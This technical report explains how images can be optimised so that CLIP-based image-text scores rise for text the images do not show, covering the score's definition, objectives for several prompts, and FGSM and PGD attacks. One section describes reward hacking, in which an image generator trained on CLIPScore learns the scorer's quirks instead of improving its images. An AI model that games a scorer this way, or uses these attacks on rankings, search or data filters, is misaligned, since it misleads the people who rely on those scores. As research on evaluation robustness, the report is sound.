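# Adversarial manipulation of CLIPScore: how altered images earn high image-text matching scores for text they do not show

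## What CLIPScore measures and what it means to fool it

CLIPScore automatically rates how well a text describes an image. A neural network called CLIP converts the image into one vector (an ordered list of numbers) and the text into another, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers introduced it in 2021 to grade machine-written captions. Others have since used it to rank image generators, clean training data and steer the training of new models.

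An attacker can adjust an image's pixels so that its CLIPScore for a chosen text is far higher than that of an image that actually shows what the text describes, even though a person looking at the altered image sees an unrelated scene or only coloured noise. The altered image is a fooling image, and the chosen text is the target prompt.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe two networks that they trained side by side. The image encoder takes in pixels and puts out a vector. The text encoder does the same for a string of words. Both vectors have the same length, 512 numbers in the version that CLIPScore uses, so a program can compare them directly. The usual comparison is the cosine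 of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The team searched for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per query to keep the subjects roughly in balance. Each training batch contained 32,768 real pairs, out of about 1.07 billion possible combinations of its images and texts. For each image, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) turns the cosines with all the texts in the batch into probabilities, and the loss is larger when the true text has a lower probability. The same calculation is done for each text across all the images. Over many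 batches, training raises the cosines of real pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs.

This objective rewards a true caption for having a higher cosine with the image than the other captions in the batch, but that cosine need not be close to 1. The loss multiplies every cosine by a learned factor of up to 100 before comparing them. At a factor of 100, a true caption whose cosine is just 0.15 higher than that of each of the 32,767 other captions already receives 99% of the probability, so a higher cosine would reduce the loss very little.

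In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous paintings against their ten titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the others. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18, often more than a real painting with the wrong title. Good matches stay near 0.3 partly because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, a separation called the modality gap. But one image that Freiberger and colleagues optimised to score highly got 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles.

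### The formula and its three scales

Before CLIPScore, most metrics for image captioning compared a machine's caption with several captions that people had written for the same picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped these references and used CLIP's cosine instead. Their recipe takes a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, which works on images of 224 by 224 pixels. It puts the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, because this slightly improved agreement with human raters, and then computes a vector **c** for the caption and a vector **v** for the image. The score is

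$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0)$$

The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues generally saw raw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1, like the scales of other metrics. They never observed a negative cosine, but they set negative values to zero as a precaution because a companion metric that uses reference captions takes a harmonic mean, which is undefined for negative values.

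A raw cosine of 0.30 therefore becomes 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. The rescaling does not change the ranking of images or captions. Any raw cosine above 0.4 gives a CLIPScore greater than 1. Hessel and colleagues warn that they chose the factor for ViT-B/32 and that a larger version of CLIP could have a different spread of cosines.

Many papers that report "CLIPScore" mean something other than this formula. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, defines it as the raw cosine. So do *InternVL-U* (2026), on a model that generates and edits images, and *ReCAST* (2026), on reinforcement learning for image generators. A scaling constant does appear in *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), which grades descriptions of disaster damage in satellite pictures. Elsewhere the convention is to multiply the cosine by 100. The software library TorchMetrics does so, according to its documentation page,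 Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, and so does *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026). One pair of values looks quite different on the three scales:

| Scale | Formula | A good match | A fooling image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | cos | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CLIPScore as first defined | 2.5 × max(cos, 0) | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| Cosine times 100 | 100 × max(cos, 0) | 30 | 55 |

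Scores also depend on the version of CLIP. In an example in the TorchMetrics documentation, random pixels score about 24 out of 100 for "a photo of a cat". That is a raw cosine of 0.24, well above what Freiberger and colleagues got for noise with a different CLIP model and different texts. Scores from two papers may not be comparable even when both use the same scale. Figures below are raw cosines unless marked otherwise.

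### What the original tests covered

The case for CLIPScore rested on its agreement with human judgments. In the Flickr8K-Expert collection, judges graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (the caption has nothing to do with the image) to 4 (it describes the image without errors). Hessel and colleagues compared these grades with each metric's scores using Kendall's tau-c, a rank correlation that reaches 100 when two rankings agree completely. CLIPScore reached 51.2. SPICE, which parses captions into a graph of their content, reached 44.9, even though it used four or five human captions per image and CLIPScore used none. The strongest earlier metric, ViLBERTScore-F, uses both the image and the human captions and came much closer, at 50.1.

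Another test, the FOIL benchmark, replaces a noun in a correct caption with a similar one, such as "dog" with "cat" (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment*). Across 32,000 images, the true caption got the higher CLIPScore 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for SPICE was 75.5% with one reference caption and 86.1% with four. Some reference-based metrics did better than CLIPScore, including a version of BERTScore with 88.6% from a single reference.

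Hessel and colleagues also worried that CLIP might have memorised popular test images, so they gathered 250 personal photographs that had never been online. Each photograph had two machine-written captions, and CLIPScore preferred the same caption as the majority of three human raters in 86% of cases. On news photographs, it picked the caption that people favoured only 65% of the time, against 93% for the best reference-based metric. It did badly there because news captions often give names and circumstances that no one could tell from the picture.

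These are good results for literal captions of everyday photographs, and they help explain why Gomes and colleagues could call the metric widely adopted by 2025. But all the tests vary the caption and use existing images, such as holiday snapshots, screenshots and clip art, without altering them. Even FOIL, the only test designed to mislead, changes only words. An attacker instead keeps the text fixed and searches for values of the 150,528 numbers that make up a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. High average agreement on ordinary photographs does not limit the score such a search can reach, so the tests are not evidence for or against CLIPScore's reliability on optimised images.

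A later experiment suggests that the score is sensitive even to changes that are not optimised to affect it. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) took images generated by Stable Diffusion 3 and added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change too small to see. On the times-100 scale, the score moved by 0.74 on average and by 7.30 in the worst case. In the same study, the average scores of the best and worst of four generators differed by only 0.63 (26.39 against 25.76). The comparison is a little unfair because those averages cover 1,000 prompts, and shifts in individual images may partly cancel, but 7.30 points is still a large change for a single image.

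### Who gains from a higher score

Rankings of image generators create one incentive to manipulate CLIPScore. *LogicVal*, from October 2026, still lists CLIPScore among three widely used measures of whether a generated image follows its prompt. A team can improve its generator's position in such a ranking by raising the score, whether or not the images improve.

CLIPScore is also used to filter training data. Web-scale collections contain many images whose text has nothing to do with them. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular remedy, which is to run a ready-made CLIP model over the collection and keep the pairs with the highest cosine. The standard baseline on DataComp, a benchmark for such filters, keeps the top 30%. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) still used this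 baseline for comparison when an AI agent tried to design better filters, and the selection method proposed in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) did not beat filtering by CLIPScore. An image with a falsely high score would pass this kind of filter even though its caption is wrong.

In image search, the system ranks pictures by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. Freiberger and colleagues point out that a single fooling image that scores highly for many queries could rank first for all of them. They suggest that a censor could use this to bury pictures on unwelcome topics, or an advertiser could use it to show a product to people searching for another brand. An attacker might only need to post the image online, where a search engine could add it to its database without human review. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper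 does not report any attacks on a live service.

In the remaining use, CLIPScore can be fooled without an attacker. Developers of image generators often continue training with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes images, a scoring function rates them, and training shifts the model towards images that score well. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes a setting where the reward is the plain sum of CLIPScore and two scores of human preference. Such training is prone to reward hacking, where the model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring without improving the images.

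*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show how an image generator trained on CLIPScore can end up learning from the scorer's quirks. A common training method compares each image with others made for the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Four images with CLIPScores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 then get training weights of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Four images at 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 get exactly the same weights, although differences of a thousandth may be pure noise. This training changes the generator rather than the pixels of one chosen image, but both methods optimise for a higher score.

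### What counts as a fooling image

An altered image fools CLIPScore if its score for the target prompt rises while the image still does not show what the prompt describes. Painting a dog into a landscape raises the score for "a dog", but this does not fool CLIPScore because the image now shows a dog. Random noise does not show the Mona Lisa, but it scores only 0.18 for that title, so it does not fool CLIPScore either.

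How far the score must rise is a matter of choice. Freiberger and colleagues ask for a lot: the fooling image has to outscore the true picture for every prompt it targets,

$$s(x_{\text{fool}}, c_k) > s(x_k, c_k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $s$ is the raw cosine, $c_k$ is one of the target prompts and $x_k$ is an image that really matches it. The other condition depends on human eyes. In their wording, the image must be "unrecognizable or unrelated" to the prompt, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, a more recent attack on the same score, use almost the same test.

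An unrecognisable fooling image usually starts from random pixels, which the attacker changes in whatever way raises the score. The image that scored 0.54 to 0.55 on the ten painting titles was of this kind. A fooling image can also start as an ordinary photograph that the attacker alters slightly, within a perturbation budget (written ε) that caps how far any pixel value may move from the original. With a cap of 15 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, Freiberger and colleagues made a picture that scored 0.45 to 0.49 and still clearly resembled a natural image, apart from some odd surface patterns. The altered photograph is harder for a person to catch than the unrecognisable image, which would be obvious at a glance, but this difference matters only if someone looks at the images.

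Much smaller changes can be enough. In an experiment in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), the task was to judge whether an edited photograph matched a text describing the edit. With changes capped at 2 out of 255, an attack raised the scores of unedited photographs and of noise, and lowered those of good edits. Under the standard CLIP model, the unedited photographs and even the noise then scored higher than the good edits. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with caps of 10 or less, but their image had to match many prompts at once, which probably explains much of the difference.

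An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the score. Attackers normally have this access to CLIPScore, because Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights and code, and anyone can download the model that does the scoring. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the scores, as might happen when a search company keeps its model private. The attack is then harder but still possible. The black-box image that Freiberger and colleagues produced scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the ten titles, which was far below their best white-box result but still level with or above every real painting.

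## Writing the objective: one target prompt or many

Before searching for a fooling image, the attacker has to choose an objective, which is the number to raise during the search. If there is only one target prompt, the image's CLIPScore for that prompt is enough, but several prompts give the image several scores, which the attacker must combine. An image with a high combined score can still score low on some of the prompts.

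### A single target prompt

Let $\mathbf{g}(x)$ be the vector that CLIP's image encoder computes from an image $x$, and $\mathbf{f}$ the vector of the target prompt. A hat marks a vector rescaled to length 1, so that a dot product of two such vectors is their cosine. The attacker looks for the image that maximises

$$s(x) = \hat{\mathbf{g}}(x)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{f}}.$$

The attacker computes $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ once, from the exact string the scorer will use, including CLIPScore's opening words "A photo depicts". The objective leaves out the factor of 2.5. It also leaves out the rule that turns negative values into zero, because a score stuck at zero would give the search no direction to move in.

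To raise $s$, the attacker first works out how the image vector should move. Moving it along its own direction only makes it longer, and the cosine ignores length. What remains is the part of $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ at right angles to the image vector, so the gradient on the unit sphere (the direction of steepest increase) is

$$\nabla_{\hat{\mathbf{g}}}\, s = \hat{\mathbf{f}} - s\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}.$$

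Following the gradient of the cosine with respect to the image vector turns that vector towards the text vector by the shortest route. For example, an image vector of (1, 0) and a text vector of (0.30, 0.95) have a cosine of 0.30, and the gradient is (0, 0.95). Adding a tenth of the gradient to the image vector and rescaling the result to unit length raises the cosine to 0.39.

If the image vector has not been rescaled, the gradient is the same expression divided by the vector's length. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) derives this for the training of such encoders and gives the gradient's size as $\sin\theta/\|\mathbf{g}\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. When an attack doubles the cosine of a good match from 0.3 to 0.6, the angle falls from about 73° to 53°, but its sine falls only from 0.95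 to 0.80. The gradient therefore weakens by only about 16% if the vector's length stays constant.

The attacker cannot set the image vector directly, only the pixels. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_x s = J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{g}}\, s.$$

$J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each of the vector's 512 numbers responds to each of the 150,528 pixel values, about 77 million entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the product without writing out the table. It starts from the desired change in the vector's direction and works back through the encoder layer by layer. This gives one number per pixel value, which is how fast the score would rise if that value increased slightly, regardless of how the picture looks to a person.

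The single-prompt objective can raise the score far above that of real pictures. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and raised the cosine with prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" until it reached 0.6, about twice what a well-matched photograph gets. They also reached 0.6 with a string of random letters as the target. This is expected, because the formula uses the prompt only as a direction, whether or not the text means anything.

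Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, used the same objective with a model from OpenCLIP, a public family of CLIP-type models. They made a separate image for each of 1,000 prompts of the form "a photo of a {class}" by changing a few hundred pixel values of a white canvas. The mean cosine rose from 0.18 to 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. The intended prompt was the best match for 94.1% of the images, even though the objective has no term that lowers the scores for the other 999 prompts.

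### Combining several prompts

The obvious way to target $N$ prompts at once is to average their cosines. Because the dot product is linear, the average simplifies:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x) = \hat{\mathbf{g}}(x)\cdot\mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\mathbf{f}}_i.$$

This is the single-prompt objective with the mean text vector $\mathbf{m}$ in place of one prompt's vector. Its gradient on the sphere is $\mathbf{m} - \bar{s}\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}$, so each step takes no more compute with a thousand prompts than with one.

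Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, based an attack on this simplification. They averaged the vectors of 100 random captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, then changed each pixel value in a photograph by at most 16 out of 255 to bring the photograph's vector close to that mean. The model was ImageBind, a relative of CLIP that also handles sound. Among 5,000 ordinary photographs, the altered one ranked first for 85.1% of 25,000 captions, almost none of which had been used to make it. Targeting the single most central caption instead of the mean reduced this to 11.8%, which suggests that the average of many prompts is a much better target than one well-chosen prompt.

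An attacker may also want to keep an image out of the results for some queries. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attack systems that search document pages. They add the image's cosines with the queries they want to capture and subtract its cosines with the queries they want to avoid. The objective is still a dot product with one fixed vector, but every query counts equally, so dozens of unwanted queries can outweigh a single wanted one unless the attacker rebalances the terms.

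A high average can hide a failure on one prompt. Suppose an attacker targets three prompts and has two candidate images. Image A has cosines of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.15 with the prompts, and image B has 0.42 for all three. A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.42. But if true images score about 0.3, A scores below them on the third prompt, and only B beats them on all three.

Freiberger and colleagues avoid this by maximising the lowest cosine instead of the average. Written as a loss to minimise, their objective is

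$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{k}\, s(x, c_k).$$

Maximizing the lowest cosine across the prompts is meant to keep the search from settling on an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest badly. Under this objective, an image whose lowest cosine is 0.42 ranks above one whose lowest is 0.15. Each step uses only the gradient for the prompt with the lowest cosine. Once that prompt overtakes another, the next step uses the gradient for the new lowest-scoring prompt. This should leave the scores nearly equal at the end, as they are for the image that got 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten painting titles.

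FoCLIP keeps the average but subtracts a penalty for uneven scores. The full loss that Chen and colleagues minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_N) \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}},$$

where the last term is the pixel-range penalty, which discourages pixel values outside a chosen interval. The variance is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. For A the distances are 0.15, 0.15 and −0.30, which gives a variance of 0.045, and for B it is zero. A's penalised average is therefore 0.45 − 0.045α against 0.42 for B, and B wins once α exceeds about 0.67.

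The gradient shows how the penalty works. Leaving the pixel term aside, each step combines the gradients of the individual prompts with weights

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N}\bigl(1 - 2\alpha\,(s_i - \bar{s})\bigr),$$

which add up to 1. Prompts with below-average scores get more weight.

| Objective | Image A | Image B | Weights of the three prompts at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
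| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Average minus variance (α = 1) | 0.405 | 0.42 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.53 |

Too large a penalty can make the objective favor worse images. At image A, the weights of the two good prompts turn negative once α passes 3.3, and the search then lowers their scores to reduce the variance. Raising B's first two cosines to 0.60 and leaving the third at 0.42 gives an image that is better on two prompts and no worse on the third, but its variance is 0.0072, and the objective rates it below B for α above about 17. Using the minimum avoids this problem, since raising one cosine cannot reduce it. Chen and colleagues do not report the α they used, so it is hard to tell whether this matters in practice.

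The minimum has a different weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, point out that putting all the weight on the worst term can make the search unstable. In their softened version the weights can vary, but they pay a price for straying from equality. For an attack on prompts, it would be

$$\max_x\, \min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, s_i(x) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)^2,$$

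where the weights are never negative and sum to 1. At γ = 0 this is the minimum, and as γ grows it approaches the average. Solving for the weights gives $w_i = 1/N - (s_i - \bar{s})/\gamma$ as long as none of them falls below zero. Those are exactly FoCLIP's weights with α = N/(2γ), and the values of the two objectives agree as well. So a moderate variance penalty is a softened minimum. They part ways only when α is large, because Wang and colleagues stop at a weight of zero where FoCLIP's formula continues into negative numbers.

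Wang and colleagues compared their softened worst case with plain averaging in attacks on image classifiers. In one test, a single perturbation had to fool a classifier on groups of five handwritten digits. Averaging fooled the classifier on 79% of the images, but on all five at once in only 38% of the groups. The softened worst case fooled it on 72% of the images and on all five in 54% of the groups. These numbers will not apply to an attack on CLIPScore, where several prompts share one image rather than several images sharing one perturbation, but the trade-off is the same as the one between A and B.

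The average is sometimes a better objective than the minimum. If the image can't score well on one prompt, optimizing the minimum focuses on that prompt at the expense of others that could succeed. Complete success can be very rare. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) attacked a classifier trained to resist attacks, and the share of groups fooled in full was mostly zero, so the comparison had to use average success instead. An attacker who wants to rank first in as many searches as possible, and accepts losing some, has good reason to use the average.

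### How high the average can go

The target prompts themselves limit what any image can achieve. The average is $\hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\mathbf{m}$, and since $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ has length 1, this dot product cannot exceed the length of $\mathbf{m}$. It equals that length only if the image vector points exactly along $\mathbf{m}$. The squared length of $\mathbf{m}$ is the sum of all dot products between text vectors, divided by $N^2$. Each of the $N$ vectors contributes 1 with itself, and the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different vectors contribute ρ on average, where ρ is the mean pairwise cosine. Therefore

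$$\bar{s}(x) \;\le\; \|\mathbf{m}\| = \sqrt{\frac{N + N(N-1)\rho}{N^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

For ten prompts with ρ = 0.4, the ceiling is √0.46, or about 0.68. It is 1 for one prompt and approaches √ρ as the number of prompts grows. The lowest of several cosines cannot exceed their average, so the same ceiling applies to the minimum.

This makes attacks on many prompts look less surprising. If true images score 0.3, an image vector can average more than that across any number of prompts, provided ρ is above 0.09. The value of 0.4 is only an illustration, but measured values are also well above 0.09. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average of about 0.3 between MS COCO captions, which would put the ceiling for ten prompts at 0.61. Short class labels form a tight cluster in CLIP's space, according to *When Text and Images Don't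 Mix* (2024), and a tighter cluster raises the ceiling.

The value of ρ can be estimated for ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that caption vectors, before rescaling, lie in a shell around a mean point well away from the origin. The distance from the origin to that point is 1.03 times the typical spread around it, which implies a ρ of roughly 1.03²/(1 + 1.03²), or 0.51, and a ceiling of about 0.75 for ten typical captions.

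Given an image's average score, the formula also gives the minimum similarity among its target texts. The ten-title image of Freiberger and colleagues averaged 0.54, which is possible only if the titles have a mean pairwise cosine of at least 0.22. Chen and colleagues report an average of nearly 0.66 on the same titles, which requires a mean pairwise cosine of at least 0.37. That much similarity is plausible for ten texts that all name a famous artwork and its artist.

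If every pair of prompts is equally similar, a vector along $\mathbf{m}$ has the same cosine with each prompt, and it maximizes both the average cosine and the minimum. The choice between the two objectives matters when some prompts are outliers. Levi and Gilboa show that a caption's average cosine with other captions is proportional to its cosine with their mean vector, and that captions about common subjects lie closer to that mean. An image optimized toward $\mathbf{m}$ will therefore tend to score lowest on the unusual prompts.

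The ceiling applies to vectors, and there may be no image that the encoder maps to the ideal one. For ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues found that a vector along the mean of all the captions would have an average cosine of 0.454 with them. This is close to the formula's estimate of 0.47, the square root of the captions' mean pairwise cosine of 0.219. The image they optimised reached 0.392, or 86% of the ceiling, while real photographs averaged 0.311 with their own captions. They limited how much each pixel value could change, which may explain part of the shortfall. The attack did not need the ideal vector, since anything clearly above 0.311 would beat a typical photograph.

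### Does FoCLIP's theory explain its success?

Chen and colleagues use the gradients of their loss to explain why FoCLIP can raise the score while the picture still looks good. In their account, the three terms of the loss push the image vector away from the natural-image manifold (the set of vectors that real pictures produce) along three "approximately orthogonal pathways", meaning directions nearly at right angles to one another.

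The gradients are correct apart from a constant factor missing from the pixel term, but the interpretation is much less well supported. Chen and colleagues note that the gradient of the average is at right angles to the image vector, and they attribute the vector's departure from the manifold to this sideways motion. But every gradient of a cosine has this property, including the one that would bring a real photograph closer to its own caption, so the property doesn't show whether the vector leaves the region of real pictures.

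The average term pulls the image vector towards the centre of the prompts. The paper also attributes this effect to the variance term, which does not produce it by itself. An image vector at right angles to every prompt has a cosine of zero with all of them, so the variance is zero and the penalty is fully satisfied. The paper adds that the variance term amplifies the differences between prompts, but minimising a variance does the opposite. The pixel term has a gradient of zero for every pixel value inside the allowed interval, and it depends on how bright a pixel is, not on fine texture. The formula therefore does not support the claim that this term concentrates the changes in fine colour and texture patterns.

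Chen and colleagues assert the right angles but do not measure them. For two of the three terms, a rough check is possible on paper. If each pair of image A's three text vectors has a cosine of 0.4, the direction that raises the average and the direction that lowers the variance are 67° apart rather than 90°. In this set-up the angle approaches 90° as the scores even out, but by then the variance term has almost no effect. The calculation also gives angles between movements of the image vector, and backpropagation does not preserve angles when it turns such movements into pixel changes.

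The pixel term is harder to describe by direction, because it has none while every pixel value stays within the interval. The paper's ablation drops terms from the loss and compares the resulting scores and images. This can show whether a term is useful, but not the angle between its gradient and the others. A direct test would compute the three pixel gradients at the same image, at several points during the attack, and report the cosines between them, which would take little compute.

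## Finding the image: gradient steps, and search without gradients

Once the attacker has chosen an objective, they need a procedure for turning a starting image into one with a high score. Backpropagation gives the slope of the score for every pixel value, but not how far to move each value, and gradient methods differ mainly in how they decide this. An attacker who cannot see the model's weights cannot use backpropagation, so they have to try changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

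### A single signed step

The simplest gradient attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which changes the image only once. The attacker computes the slope for every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x s(x)\bigr).$$

Any value that ends up outside the valid range goes back to the nearest end of it. A pixel value with a slope of 0.0001 moves exactly as far as one with a slope of 0.001. This looks wasteful, but it is the best choice when the only limit is a cap on each separate value. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to it, a small change to the whole image alters the score by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each term depends on its own $\delta_i$ alone, and it is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the full allowance in the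 direction of the slope. The total rise is then

$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) were building a system that makes pictures from text by searching for images with a high CLIP score, but the straightforward version gave poor pictures. To see why, they applied one signed gradient step with a small ε to a natural photograph. The new image looked almost identical but had a much higher score.

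Their other test searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image-generating network, instead of pixels. The search started from a picture of a dog, and the target prompt was "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. So an attack can happen even when every candidate comes from a generator trained on real photographs. Each test is only one illustrated example, and neither gives a success rate.

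### Why changes too small to see add up

At CLIPScore's resolution, the sum in the formula has 150,528 terms, one for each pixel value. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the cosine by 0.08, for example from 0.22 to 0.30, and may change each value by at most 2 out of 255. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the average slope has to be

$$\frac{0.08}{150{,}528 \times 2/255} \approx 0.00007.$$

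With a slope this small, changing a single value from 0 to 1 would change the cosine by less than 0.0001. Changing it by 2/255 raises the cosine by only about 0.0000005. The rise of 0.08 is the sum of 150,528 such changes, all positive.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect. If every value moves up or down by 2/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, a square root of about 388 here. If the slopes are all the same size, random noise typically moves the cosine by about 0.0002, while the signed step moves it by 0.08. A score that hardly changes under random noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

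All of this is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the slopes stay the same while the image changes. In practice the slopes change too, so a signed step can raise the score by more or less than the formula predicts.

### Free descent on the pixels

An attacker can also take many steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. Gradient descent does this with the update

$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} - \eta\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t}),$$

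where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the score with a minus sign, for a single prompt) and η is the learning rate. Every pixel value moves in proportion to its slope. Nothing holds the image near its starting point, which is why this report calls the method free descent.

Freiberger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of free descent from a random image, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each value's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, so a value with a small but steady slope moves about as fast as one with a large slope. Chen and colleagues started from a picture of sunflowers and ran 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of 7. With their momentum setting, each step carries over half of the previous one. The two learning rates are closer in effect than they look, because Adam rescales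 the tiny slopes, while plain descent needs a large multiplier to make up for them.

Unconstrained gradient descent can push pixel values outside the range that an image file can store. Salvatore and colleagues prevented this by clipping every value to between 0 and 1 after each step as they searched from noise to a cosine of 0.6. They used ViT-B/32, as CLIPScore does. In that model, white noise has a cosine of about 0.25 with short prompts such as "an image of a cat", so the search more than doubled the cosine while keeping the image valid.

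### Projected gradient descent

If the picture has to stay close to a particular photograph, the attacker can combine repeated steps with a cap. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small signed step of size α and then clips the result:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x^{t}))\bigr).$$

The operation Π returns every pixel value to the interval from $x_{\text{orig}}-\varepsilon$ to $x_{\text{orig}}+\varepsilon$, and to the valid range. With α = 1 and ε = 15, a value that starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale rises by 1 per step while its slope stays positive, and reaches 115 after 15 steps. The next step would make it 116, but Π returns it to 115. If the slope later turns negative, the value can fall as far as 85. A value that starts at 5 can rise to 20 but can fall only to 0, the lowest valid value. Because the interval is always centred on the original photograph's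 value, no number of steps can move a pixel value more than ε from where it started.

The advantage over FGSM is that each step uses a newly computed gradient. *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (Daw, Chung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on ViT-B/32. The goal was to make a captioning program built on CLIP overlook one of two objects in a photograph. One version of the objective raised the score of a caption that omitted the object and lowered the score of the original caption. An attack succeeded if the program's new caption left out the chosen object and kept the other.

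In attacks meant to hide an object in each of 50 photographs, one signed gradient step succeeded 38% of the time. PGD succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, depending on how the cap measured the size of the change. The single step also altered the pictures more, with a mean squared error of 62, against 23 for PGD with a cap on each pixel value. Raising a CLIPScore is a different task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a single step is a weak test of the score.

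Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) give the clearest measurements of PGD with one target text in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They assigned a random label to each of 100 ImageNet photographs, inserted it in the phrase "A photo of a …", and ran 7,500 steps against ImageBind, whose image encoder started out as CLIP's. Before the attack, the average cosine between the photographs and their random labels was 0.09, compared with 0.29 for photographs with correct labels.

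When each pixel value could change by at most 1 out of 255, the attack raised the average cosine from 0.09 to 0.57, and the random label became the best match for 93% of the photographs. With a cap of 4, the average was 0.87 and the random label was the best match for every photograph. Caps of 16 and 32 gave averages of 0.96 and 0.97. The gains shrink because a cosine cannot exceed 1. AudioCLIP, another relative of CLIP, has lower scores overall, but with a cap of 1 the attack still raised the average from 0.07 to 0.36, while correct labels averaged 0.14.

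For an input of 150,528 values, a rise of 0.48 under a cap of 1/255 requires an average slope of about 0.0008 along the way, which is 12 times the 0.00007 in the earlier example. Slopes in this family of models can evidently be much steeper than an attacker needs.

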